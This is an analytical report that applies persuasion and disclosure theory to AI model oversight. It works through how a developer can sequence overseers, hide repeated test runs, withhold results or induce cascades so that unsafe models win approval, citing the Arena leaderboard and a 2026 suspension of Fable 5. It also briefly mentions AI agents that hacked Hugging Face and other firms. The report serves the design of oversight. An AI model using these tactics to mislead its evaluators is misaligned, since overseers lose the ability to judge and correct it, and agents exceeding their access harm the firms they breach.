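A developer that needs both approvals gains nothing from private files. Bardhi and Guo study this case, and one of their examples is an industry representative who must persuade several regulators. If the regulators all care about the same fact, the representative does exactly as well as if they faced only the strictest one, whether the evidence is public or private. The strict regulator's presence benefits the lenient one, whose payoff in the running example rises from zero to about 0.31 because it approves far fewer unsafe models.

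A developer that needs only one approval gains the most from private files. It does best if different unsafe models pass the two tests. Two-thirds of unsafe models then get past the lenient overseer and another quarter get past the strict one, so 11 out of 12 get at least one approval. A developer could hardly arrange this so precisely, but even if the two results were independent, 75% of unsafe models would get at least one approval. A customer who accepts a clean opinion from any recognised auditor lets developers benefit in this way.

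A sender can influence voting committees in a similar way. Alonso and Câmara (2016) studied a sender who persuades voters with public evidence only. Bardhi and Guo find that private evidence gives a very different result when approval doesn't require a unanimous vote. The sender can then win approval every time if it can base each member's evidence on what matters to all the members, but not if each member's evidence must concern only that member's own area. A panel of overseers that decides by majority would therefore have a strong reason to pool its evidence before voting.

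Most real arrangements fall between fully public and fully private. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) study receivers who each see some of a sender's channels. They prove that overlap restricts the sender only where one receiver sees everything another sees. Partial overlap does not, because the sender can split a message across channels so that no single channel reveals anything.

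In the running example, the developer's gain depends on which overseer sees the other's evidence. Suppose the strict overseer sees everything the lenient one sees, but not the reverse. The developer can give the lenient overseer its usual test, then give the strict one a harder test of the models that passed. It still expects 1.458 approvals. If instead the lenient overseer sees everything the strict one sees, the developer falls back to 1.25, because the lenient overseer now also sees the failures that make the strict one refuse.

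One-way sharing therefore removes the developer's gain only if it runs from the strict overseer to the lenient one. Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, but nothing goes back to the evaluators. By this reasoning, the arrangement removes the gain only if the AI Office is the more lenient of the two.

### When an overseer can treat silence as bad news

In all these cases, the overseer learns the result of the test meant for it. A developer may also be able to withhold results, although there is a well-known argument that doing so should not work.

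Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of persuasion games, including one between a regulated firm and its regulator. If the regulator can detect that the firm has withheld something, it should assume the worst, so the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

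Suppose developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 or 30, each equally likely. If nobody discloses, an overseer should expect a silent developer to have the average score, 60. Developers with 90 or 70 would then rather show their scores. Once they do, the overseer should expect a silent developer to have 40, the average of 50 and 30, so a developer with 50 discloses too. Only a developer with 30 stays silent, and the overseer can infer its score from that.

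For this to work, disclosure must place little burden on the developer, and the overseer must be able to verify what it receives and know that the developer has a result. AI overseers will often not know whether the developer has one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considers company managers who may or may not have private information about their firms. Investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Managers therefore disclose results above some cut-off and stay silent about the rest, and investors penalize their silence less than they would if they knew the managers were informed.

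Withholding a test result can change an overseer's verdict. Suppose the lenient overseer has seen one passed test and believes the model is safe with probability 75%. The developer may also have run a second test, which a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, but the overseer has heard nothing about it. If the overseer is certain that the developer ran the second test, its belief should fall to 27%. If it thinks the chance was only 50%, its belief should fall to 65%, and it will still approve. The developer can hide a failure and keep its approval as long as the overseer puts the chance of a second test below 62.5%.

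An overseer needs to know which tests took place, and a test register is meant to provide that information. Being more suspicious does not solve the problem, because an overseer that assumed every test it could imagine had been run and failed would refuse developers that had never run those tests.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may suddenly disclose information they had withheld, if it shows that things are not as bad as investors feared. An overseer might see the same pattern if a leak or an incident prompts a developer to release a moderately bad test report. The date on the report would show how long the developer had held it.

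### Showing the best of several runs

Hidden repeats of a single test are harder to notice than a missing report, because the overseer still receives a result. Suppose the overseer again has a 50% prior and the developer uses the same second test. Out of 100 models, 45 of the 50 safe ones and 10 of the 50 unsafe ones pass. A pass should raise the overseer's belief that the model is safe to 45/55, or 82%, which is enough even for the strict overseer.

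Now suppose the developer ran the test five times and showed only the best result. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe model fails all five runs 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so it passes at least once 67% of the time. Out of 100 models, about 50 safe ones and 34 unsafe ones can now produce a pass. The exact probability that a model with a pass is safe is 59.8%, so not even the lenient overseer should approve it.

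A single hidden repeat is enough to mislead the strict overseer. A pass that is the best of two runs justifies only a 73% probability of safety, which is below that overseer's threshold, and a pass that is the best of ten justifies only 53%. The complete record would be far more informative. One pass in five runs would put the probability of safety at about 0.1%, while four passes in five would put it at 98%.

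A strict overseer that thinks it has seen the only run will approve 84% of the time. This is above the 62.5% ceiling, which applies only when the overseer understands how the developer chose the evidence. Hiding the number of runs can therefore win a developer more approvals than the best possible test design.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the runs share a blind spot, such as a type of attack that none of them tries, an unsafe model that passes once will tend to pass again. In the extreme case, if all five runs always agree, the repeats make no difference and 82% is the right belief. Most real cases probably lie between 60% and 82%.

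### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind in AI involves Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks chatbots. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some providers had privately tested several unreleased variants of a model and were free to publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten. The abstract of the paper's conference version describes a provider that tested 27 private variants and then made public a model that ranked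 second.

As with the five hidden runs, each score is partly luck, so the highest of several scores will on average exceed a typical variant's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the size of this effect but report it inconsistently. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. More variants should not bring a smaller gain, so neither figure is a reliable estimate.

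Their experiment on the real leaderboard is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any provider may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. In its simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and the gain faded as new votes came in.

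A provider that picks its best score benefits from the same noise that the margins of error measure, so those margins don't settle the question. The scores in the experiment had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, choosing the highest of 27 identical copies would add about 20 points on average, which is more than the operators' estimate but much less than 100. The operators' estimate is lower, probably because their simulated scores were based on more votes.

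Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger point that choosing a lucky variant is different from choosing a better one. If a provider tests 27 variants and releases the best, users get a better model, at least by the voters' standard. Likewise, a developer that tests several versions and releases the safest has done something useful, and the overseer only needs to discount the part of the result that was luck.

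That defence fails if the public gets a different version from the one that earned the score. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena's operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants at perhaps three at a time. The operators have only partly done so. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets providers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. If the model later goes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public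 model, however, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. The policy for public models therefore comes close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's commitment assumption.

New votes automatically correct a lucky score on a leaderboard. An overseer that relies on the developer's file has to rerun the test itself to get a similar correction. Suppose the strict overseer receives the best of five runs, believes it was the only run, and repeats the test once, approving the model only if it passes again. The share of unsafe models it approves falls from 67% to 13%, while it still approves about 90% of the safe ones.

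## Estimating what a developer gains by choosing who decides first

A developer can gain from the order of decisions even if it hides nothing. Suppose both overseers see every result as soon as it exists, but the lenient one has to decide before the developer runs its second test. The lenient overseer then acts on less evidence than the strict one.

In Khantadze and colleagues' model of this situation, each overseer uses everything the developer has disclosed so far and makes a final decision. The developer fixes the order in advance, reports every result truthfully, and can design each test using earlier results. It counts each approval separately, so it wants as many as possible. The researchers compare this arrangement with one in which all overseers decide simultaneously, after one public result.

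### The two overseers in turn

When the two overseers in the running example decide together, the developer's best plan is to aim for 80% confidence, which yields an average of 1.25 approvals. The developer can get a higher average by approaching them one at a time.

The developer first runs the test it would use if the lenient overseer were the only one. Out of 100 models, 50 safe and about 33 unsafe ones pass. Both overseers see the result, so a pass raises their belief that a model is safe to 60%. The lenient overseer approves these 83 models before the strict one has to decide. The developer then runs a harder test on the 83. All 50 safe models and 12.5 of the unsafe ones pass, so a second pass raises the belief to 80% and the strict overseer approves.

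The strict overseer's chance of approving is still 5/8, but the lenient overseer's has risen from 5/8 to 5/6. The developer now expects 1.458 approvals, the same number it would have expected with private files.

The lenient overseer is worse off when the overseers decide in sequence. It then approves an unsafe model with probability 5/6 × 40%, or 1/3, compared with 5/8 × 20%, or 1/8, when both decide together. The difference, 0.208, equals the developer's entire gain. As with private files, the extra approvals all go to unsafe models, here about 21 of every 100 models, which pass the easy test and fail the hard one. In those cases the lenient overseer learns of its mistake soon afterwards but can do nothing about it. Khantadze and colleagues identify this kind of regret as a key reason a sequence helps the sender.

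The developer gains only if the lenient overseer decides first. If the strict overseer goes first, the lenient one also sees the result aimed at 80%, and the expected number of approvals falls back to 1.25. Requiring the strictest overseer to decide first would therefore remove the gain in this example.

The gain also depends on how far apart the thresholds are. For two overseers deciding the same question, it equals the prior divided by the lower threshold, minus the prior divided by the higher one. This formula holds if the prior is below both thresholds and the higher threshold is less than double the lower. With thresholds of 75% and 80%, the gain shrinks to 0.042 approvals, and with equal thresholds it is zero. Adding overseers increases the gain. Three overseers with thresholds of 60%, 70% and 80% would give 1.875 approvals if they decided together and 2.173 if they decided in sequence.

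### When order helps, and who should go first

Khantadze and colleagues' main theorem covers any number of overseers, each with its own yes-or-no question, however those questions are related. They prove that at least one order of decisions wins the developer more than having everyone decide together, unless deciding together already wins it as much as private files would. In that case, no order can improve on deciding together.

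The proof starts with an overseer from whom the developer gains less than it could in private, then changes when that overseer decides. If the public result gives this overseer more information than the developer would like, the developer can ask it to decide first, using a less informative version of the result, and release the full result to the others afterwards. If the public result gives it too little information, the developer can leave it until last and run a further test once the others have decided. Either way, the developer does better with this overseer and no worse with the rest.

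In the running example, both repairs lead to the same plan, in which the lenient overseer decides first and the strict overseer last. The lenient overseer should go first because a public test aimed at 80% gives it too much information, and the strict overseer should go last because it gets too little from a test aimed at 60%.

More generally, the developer should start with the overseer that is easiest to convince, provided that good news on one overseer's question is never bad news on another's and that each overseer would approve if it were certain of a favourable answer to its own question. The easiest to convince has the smallest gap between its prior and its threshold, and may not have the lowest threshold. Suppose one overseer cares about cyberattacks, starts at 75% and approves at 80%. Another cares about biological weapons, starts at 40% and approves at 60%. The first should decide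 first because its gap is 5 percentage points rather than 20, even though its threshold is higher. Khantadze and colleagues show that under these conditions the developer gains everything from the easiest-first order that it would gain from private files.

The result weakens when a question has more than two possible answers. For example, an overseer might distinguish between a safe model, one that is dangerous for cyberattacks and one that is dangerous for biological weapons. If all evidence that satisfies a stricter overseer would also satisfy a more lenient one, easiest-first is still the best order and better for the developer than having the overseers decide together. But the developer normally gains less from it than from private files.

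### Opposed questions and a flexible order

Sometimes good news for one overseer is bad news for another. One overseer might ask whether a model's filters are tight enough to stop attackers, and another whether they are loose enough to let security researchers work. Suppose exactly one of these is true, each is equally likely, and both overseers have thresholds of 80%.

The developer can get at most one approval if the overseers decide together, but sometimes two if they decide in turn. It first runs a test that raises the first overseer's confidence to 80% with probability 5/8 and lowers it to zero otherwise. At zero, the first overseer refuses, but the second is certain of a favourable answer and approves. At 80%, the first approves and the second's confidence is 20%, which a further test can raise to 80% one time in four. The expected number of approvals is 3/8 + 5/8 × 1.25, or about 1.156.

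Prosecutors have done something similar with juries and judges. Khantadze and colleagues describe a prosecutor who first argued that Stumpf had played the main part in the murder of Mrs Stout. Several months later, the same prosecutor presented evidence to the same judge that Wesley had shot her. Khantadze and colleagues also cite a legal study that found at least 29 death sentences in similar cases.

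A developer that can change the order as results arrive does even better. In the filter example, it can run a test that leaves one overseer at 80% and the other at 20%, then ask whichever is at 80% to decide first. The other still has a one-in-four chance of approving after a further test, so the developer expects 1.25 approvals, as many as it could win in private.

In the general version, the developer discloses evidence in small steps, so that no overseer's belief jumps past the point at which the developer wants that overseer to decide. As soon as an overseer reaches that point, the developer asks for its decision, then continues with the others. Khantadze and colleagues call this the Pacman procedure, and prove that with yes-or-no questions it always gains the developer as much as private communication would. In the running example, a fixed order already achieves this, so the procedure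 adds nothing.

The procedure also works for a sender that produces no evidence and only chooses when to ask for each decision. That probably describes part of an AI developer's position, because users and outside researchers keep producing evidence about its earlier models, and the developer often chooses when to submit a new one. But a company may have to settle the order before it gathers and discloses its evidence, as Khantadze and colleagues note for approvals across several countries. In that case, it can get only the smaller gain from a fixed order.

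### Where the gain disappears

The order in which overseers decide makes no difference when their questions are unrelated. A public test for one overseer then doesn't change the other's belief, so the developer can publish both tests at once and get the same result as if each were private. The table compares this with the other cases, all with a prior of 50%.

| Overseers' questions | Thresholds | Decide together | Fixed order | Flexible order |
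|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% and 80% | 1.25 | 1.458 | 1.458 |
| The same | 80% and 80% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Opposite | 80% and 80% | 1.00 | 1.156 | 1.25 |
| Unrelated | 60% and 80% | 1.458 | 1.458 | 1.458 |

Two AI overseers' questions about the same model are probably at least somewhat related. For example, a weakness in the model's safeguards against cyberattacks may also affect its safeguards against biological misuse.

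The gain also disappears if the developer needs every overseer's approval and the overseers think ahead. In the running example, the strict overseer alone limits the chance of full approval to 62.5%, whatever the order. When the overseers' questions are opposed, a short-sighted first overseer would approve at 80%, and the developer would then get both approvals about 16% of the time. A forward-looking first overseer would realise that its approval matters only if the second also approves. The second can approve only after new evidence has made a favourable answer to the first overseer's question unlikely, so the first should refuse even at 80%.

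When approval must be unanimous and voters are forward-looking, a developer does no better by showing them evidence in sequence than by showing it to all of them together. Khantadze and colleagues prove this for any number of voters. Each voter already reasons as though everyone after it had approved, so seeing the evidence that produced those approvals would not change its vote.

AI developers don't usually need approval from every overseer. A refusal in Europe does not stop a developer from selling in the United States, so each approval has some value by itself. The unanimity result fits best when a developer will release a model everywhere or not at all.

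A developer can still gain from choosing who decides first when approval takes a majority vote. In the paper's example, three voters each start out 50% confident that a fact is true. The first approves if that confidence reaches 70%, and the second if it reaches 80%. The third approves if it is at least 80% confident that the fact is false. If they vote together, the developer can win only by convincing the first two, which it can do 5/8 of the time.

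If the voters vote in turn, the developer first tries to make the first voter 70% sure of its fact, which succeeds 5/7 of the time. A further test then moves belief in that fact, which the second voter shares, to either 80% or 20%. The second voter approves at 80%, while at 20% the third voter is 80% sure of its own opposite fact and approves instead. The developer wins a majority every time the first voter approves, so its chance of success rises from 62.5% to 71.4%. The first voter can't protect itself by thinking ahead, because its approval settles the outcome whatever happens next.

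The gain in this example depends on the third voter asking the opposite question. If all three cared about the same fact, the developer would still need to bring belief to 80% to get a second approval, so no order could raise its chance of success above 62.5%. A majority rule alone therefore does not create a gain from sequencing when overseers agree on what "safe" means.

### Whether AI approvals are final

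In the running example, the developer gains only because the lenient overseer cannot withdraw an approval it regrets. AI approvals are less final, as Anthropic learned in June 2026.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company told the US government several times about its plan to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and private firms helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Two days after the release, Amazon gave officials a report on a way round those safeguards, and at least five other companies called the administration. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all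 users. Access returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The government had never formally approved Fable 5, but for three days its lack of objection had the same practical effect as approval. The government then reversed its position because of new evidence. The EU has a similar power in writing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

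The sooner an overseer withdraws its approval, the less the developer gains from sequencing. Suppose the lenient overseer withdraws its approval whenever the second test shows that the model is unsafe. The developer then keeps only the value it got from the approval before the withdrawal. If that is a tenth of the approval's full value, the gain from sequencing falls from 0.208 approvals to about 0.02. But even a few days on the market may be worth more than a tenth of the full value if customers who sign up at launch tend to stay.

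Overseers may also hesitate to withdraw an approval. Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw should not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study regulators that learn more about an activity once it has begun but find it hard to undo. They work out when such a regulator should commit in advance not to review the activity again. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, treat testing before approval and learning afterwards as parts of one design, in which the regulator can withdraw approval at the second stage.

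A legal right to reopen a verdict can do much less to limit the developer's gain if an overseer loses by using it. Suppose the lenient overseer loses as much by withdrawing its approval as it gains from approving a safe model. It will then leave its approval in place unless its belief that the model is safe falls below 20%. The developer can design the second test so that a failure leaves that belief at exactly 20% instead of zero. The lenient overseer then keeps its approval 83% of the time, and the strict one approves 56% of the time. The developer gets an average of 1.389 approvals, which preserves two-thirds of its original gain.

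We may soon see whether the Commission is willing to act after release. In early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The possible investigations concern AI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Both this case and the Fable 5 shutdown began with events outside the approval process, so we can't learn from either whether an overseer would reopen a verdict merely because another overseer had received a worse test result.

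### Whether an overseer can wait

Each overseer in the model must decide when its turn comes. If waiting were allowed, a lenient overseer that expects a harder test should wait for it unless the delay would reduce its payoff by more than it gains. Waiting would raise its expected payoff from zero to about 0.31, the same benefit it gets when the developer needs both approvals.

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a decision-maker who chooses when to act and an adviser who controls the information. When the adviser wants early action but cannot commit to staying quiet, it discloses immediately and does worse as a result. A developer would be in a similar position if the lenient overseer knew that more evidence was coming and had no deadline.

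Auditors under the White House agreement have no deadline, so in principle they could wait, though their contracts may set one. A testing institute that examines models before release is less free to wait. If it waits for the next test, the developer may release the model without its verdict.

### Outside evidence, unclear thresholds and truthful reports

The developer in the model also controls all the evidence. In practice, evidence can come from outside, as Amazon's report on Fable 5 did, but that does not necessarily remove the gain. Suppose the whole truth about an AI model came out between the two decisions in the running example. The strict overseer would approve only the safe half of the models, while the lenient one would already have approved 83%. If the lenient overseer's approval stands, the developer would expect 1.333 approvals, more than the 1.25 it gets when both decide together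 before the truth is known.

The possibility of outside evidence also affects when a developer discloses. In Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2021), *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, a sender tries to get an offer accepted before a deadline while outside evidence keeps arriving. The sender has an incentive to keep uncertainty high at first and persuade close to the deadline. An overseer that receives important test results just before a planned release may be seeing this strategy, although developers also finish tests late for ordinary reasons.

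It is harder to say how well developers know the overseers' thresholds. Anthropic complained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on ways round a model's safeguards. It also wrote that many weaker models could find the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and that researchers at the American testing centre considered the safeguards extremely strong. If so, the company could have judged the testers' standard correctly and still misjudged the White House's.

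Uncertainty about the overseers' thresholds reduces the gain without removing it. Suppose the developer knows that the strict overseer's threshold is 80% but thinks the lenient one's is equally likely to be 55% or 65%. It does best to aim for 65% with its first test, which wins the lenient overseer's approval 77% of the time. It expects 1.394 approvals in total, so it keeps about 70% of the gain. The developer needs to know only which overseer is easier to convince in order to choose the order, and it can often guess this from their past verdicts.

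The remaining assumption is that the developer reports its test results truthfully. It does not need to promise to run the second test, because by then the first approval is safe and the strict overseer would refuse without the test. But it may be tempted to run the second test several times and show only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) studies a sender that commits to one public test, then may secretly run more and disclose only some of the results. The paper shows that this sender always does worse than one that can commit to full reporting, if the receiver knows little about how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender sometimes benefits from showing extra results selectively.

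This seems to conflict with *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, where a sender that can withhold results may still do as well as one that cannot. The papers make different assumptions, and one important difference is probably whether the receiver knows how many extra tests were run. An AI overseer usually doesn't know. If it reasons correctly, it will discount a favourable second result, and the developer will lose some of its gain from sequencing. If it takes the result at face value, the developer can gain from both the order of the decisions and the hidden repeats.

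## Judging when one overseer's approval stops the next from looking

Later overseers often see only the verdicts of earlier ones, whereas in the sequences described so far they see all the evidence the earlier ones saw. A state office may learn that a private auditor was satisfied with a model without learning which tests the auditor ran. The office then has to decide how strong the approval is as evidence and whether to examine the model itself. A developer may be able to induce rubber-stamping, in which an overseer approves on another body's word without examining the evidence.

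### How copying starts

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The line of overseers in the opening section follows it, with a 50% prior, a 60% threshold and private tests, or signals, that are right 70% of the time. In that example, two approvals in a row were enough to make everyone else approve.

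In the same line, if the first overseer refuses, all the later ones do too. The first overseer refuses only after a bad result, which puts the next one at 30%. Even a good result of its own brings that overseer back only to 50%, still below the threshold, so it refuses too. If an approval comes first and then a refusal, the two results cancel out and the third overseer starts again at 50%.

In a long line of overseers, 62% of safe models and 11% of unsafe ones end up with a run of approvals, and the rest end up with a run of refusals. Late overseers approve about 37% of all models, compared with the 50% they would approve if they could not see each other's verdicts. Copying hurts the developer here because the threshold is above the prior, and overseers copy refusals more readily than approvals. The first verdict therefore matters a great deal to the developer, since an early refusal ends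 its chances with everyone.

Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. After 20 approvals, the record contains only two informative results, and the 21st overseer should be no more than 84% confident. If someone publishes a single bad result of the same quality, confidence drops to 70%, and the next overseer will again refuse if its own test goes badly. An overseer with a better test can end the run of approvals on its own. If its test is right 90% of the time, a bad result lowers its confidence from 84% to 38%.

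Overseers can herd even when they care about each other's decisions. An institute that wants foreign regulators to decide well has a reason to act on its own result, so that others can learn from it. But *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) studies decision-makers who want everyone to choose correctly, and finds that herding can still be an equilibrium. Each does best by acting as though only its own choice mattered, provided it expects the others to do the same. The paper describes one equilibrium and notes that better ones exist in some special cases, so goodwill among overseers may help but does not guarantee that they will avoid herding.

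### How a developer can start it on purpose

Nobody controls the cascade in the 1992 model. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) adds a sponsor who needs a group's approval and decides who receives a detailed report on the project. The sponsor can give the report to only some members (selective communication), and can also win one member's approval in order to win another's (a persuasion cascade).

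In the model, each member is unsure whether the project would benefit that member. It can read the report to learn the answer for certain, but reading reduces its payoff by c. Let p be the member's initial probability that the project would benefit it, B the benefit if it does, and L the loss if it does not. Refusing without reading is worth zero. Approving without reading is worth p × B − (1 − p) × L. Reading first is worth p × B − c, because the member then approves only when the project would benefit it.

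Comparing these payoffs gives three thresholds. Reading is better than refusing if p is at least c/B. Approving unread is better than refusing if p is at least L/(L + B), the approval threshold used throughout this report. Approving unread is better than reading if p is at least 1 − c/L. If B and L are both 1 and c is 0.1, the thresholds are 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Starting probability | What the overseer does with the file | What it does without the file |
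|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Refuses without reading it | Refuses |
| 10% to 50% | Reads it, then decides | Refuses |
| 50% to 90% | Reads it, then decides | Approves |
| Above 90% | Approves without reading it | Approves |

Suppose a developer needs approval from both an auditor and a testing institute. The auditor initially believes there is a 60% chance that the model suits it, and the institute believes there is a 40% chance. Any model that suits the institute also suits the auditor. The developer does best by giving the file only to the auditor, which reads it and approves 60% of the time. Of every 60 models the auditor approves, 40 also suit the institute, so the auditor's approval raises the institute's belief from 40% to 67%. That is above 50%, so the institute approves without reading the file. The chance of full approval is therefore 60%, compared with 40% if the developer gave the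 file to the institute and the auditor followed its decision. All the extra approvals go to models that do not suit the institute.

The institute approves without reading the file only because the developer has withheld it. After the auditor's approval, approving unread is worth 0.33 to the institute, while reading the file first would be worth 0.57. If a rule gave the institute the file from the start, the institute would read it, its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, and the developer's chance of approval would fall back to 40%.

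That remedy works only if reading the file takes little enough effort. If c were 0.35 instead of 0.1, the auditor would still read the file, but the institute would rely on the auditor's approval and not read it, even if it had the file. A right to the evidence may therefore do little for an overseer with too few staff to use it.

### Why a very friendly overseer is useless

A developer might expect to do better still if the auditor were more favourable. It does, up to a point.

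| Auditor's starting probability | Would the auditor read the file? | Institute's belief after the auditor approves | Developer's best chance of both approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 67% | 60% |
| 80% | Yes | 50% | 80% |
| 85% | Yes | 47% | 40% |
| 95% | No | 40% | 40% |

Above 80%, the auditor approves so many models that its approval no longer brings the institute to 50%. Above 90%, the auditor would not read the file, so its support gives the institute no new information. In both cases the developer has to give the file to the institute, and its chance drops to 40%. The best overseer to approach is the friendliest one whose approval would still convince the others. Caillaud and Tirole call this member the informational pivot, and it is often neither the member with the deciding vote nor the one hardest to convince.

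The cascade also depends on the two questions being related, because if they are independent, the institute learns nothing from the auditor's approval. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the questions are related as in the example, and otherwise they are independent. The auditor's approval then raises the institute's confidence only to 49%, and the cascade does not occur. An institute that cares mainly about cyberattacks should give little weight to an auditor's approval of a company's incident reporting.

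Caillaud and Tirole prove that adding an overseer with a veto can make approval more likely. Suppose half of all overseers start at 16% and half at 9%, with the same costs as before. A developer that faces one of them at random succeeds only if it draws the more favourable kind and that overseer likes what it reads, which happens 8% of the time. If the developer faces two and needs both, there is a 75% chance that at least one is the more favourable kind, and it gives the file to that one. If the questions are closely enough related, the other approves too, because even an overseer that started at 9% moves to 56% after the first approval. The chance of success rises to 12%. This result depends on the developer choosing who reads the file. A second veto from an overseer that reads the file itself can only reduce the developer's chance.

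The developer may do even better by hiding which overseers have read the file. Suppose two overseers care about the same fact, and each initially gives it a 40% chance of being true. In an ordinary cascade, one reads the file, the other follows, and the developer succeeds 40% of the time. Now suppose the developer secretly gives the file to one overseer a quarter of the time, to the other a quarter of the time, and to neither half the time. An overseer without the file thinks the other may well have read it, and so is just willing to approve. Half of the models go unexamined, and the chance of approval rises to 70%.

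This trick fails if the overseers tell each other whether they have been given anything to read, even if they don't share the file or their conclusions. A short public statement of what each body examined is therefore unusually useful for AI oversight, given how little effort it takes.

The ordinary cascade is harder to break by letting overseers talk to each other. In the model, an auditor that has read the file and likes the project does not want the institute to read it too, because the institute might reject the project. Caillaud and Tirole warn that this result depends on the assumption that reading the file gives a certain answer. Tests of AI models are far from certain, so an auditor with doubts might welcome a second opinion.

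### Choosing a hard test first

If later overseers see only a pass or a fail, a developer may prefer a test that is hard to pass. Gill and Sgroi (2008) add a public test to the cascade model in *Sequential Decisions with Tests*. A hard test is less likely to be passed than an easy one, but passing it has more influence on people who choose later. They find that the sender always chooses to be tested and prefers a tough test to an easy or neutral one.

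In the line of overseers whose tests are 70% accurate, 37% of models end with a run of approvals when there is no public test. If the developer first uses a public test in which a pass raises everyone's confidence in the model to 60%, about 83% of models pass. Only 57% of all models end with a run of approvals, though, because a bad private result can still make an overseer refuse. If a pass instead raises everyone's confidence to 78%, only 64% of models pass, but all of them win approval from everyone because even an overseer with a bad private result is still 60% confident.

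A soft test is sometimes better than a tough one. In *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (2012), Gill and Sgroi model a firm that can adjust its price after seeing the result of a public review. It can lower the price to limit the damage from a failure, or raise it to gain more from passing a difficult test. Such a firm chooses either the toughest or the softest reviewer available, never one in between. AI developers can't usually compensate an overseer for a bad result in this way, so the earlier paper probably applies to them more closely.

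*Herd Design* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) is relevant when a developer designs each overseer's private evidence. It gives the exact conditions under which a sender can do as well with people who see each other's choices as with people who don't. Under those conditions, the best evidence differs greatly from the best evidence for one person alone.

The developer's best test for a single lenient overseer works badly on a line of them. All safe models and two-thirds of unsafe ones pass this test. Suppose each overseer runs it independently. An overseer then refuses only if the model fails, and only unsafe models fail, so the first refusal reveals to everyone that the model is unsafe. An unsafe model has less than a 2% chance of passing ten tests in a row, so in a long line the developer wins approval for little more than the 50% of models that are safe. To influence the whole line,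 it needs evidence whose failures reveal less, or it must get every overseer to rely on the same single test.

### Easiest first or most credible first

According to the previous section, a developer should usually start with the overseer that is easiest to convince. Caillaud and Tirole's result seems to conflict with this, because an overseer can be too easy to convince. The two results differ mainly in what the later overseer can see.

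In the example of two overseers with thresholds of 60% and 80%, if the strict overseer sees all the evidence, including a second test, it does not need to trust the lenient one's judgement.

Suppose instead that the second overseer knows only the first's verdict and threshold, not the test results. An approval from the lenient overseer shows only that the evidence reached 60%, so the strict one refuses. If the strict overseer goes first and approves, the lenient one also approves, because the evidence must have reached 80%.

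| What the overseer who goes second sees | Expected approvals, lenient first | Expected approvals, strict first |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, including a second test | 1.458 | 1.25 |
| Only the first verdict | 0.833 | 1.25 |

A rule requiring the strictest overseer to decide first removes the developer's gain when overseers share evidence. When they share only verdicts, the developer would choose that order anyway. The later overseers then have little reason to look for themselves, so they would rely on a single examination, though a good one.

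### How readily people follow in experiments

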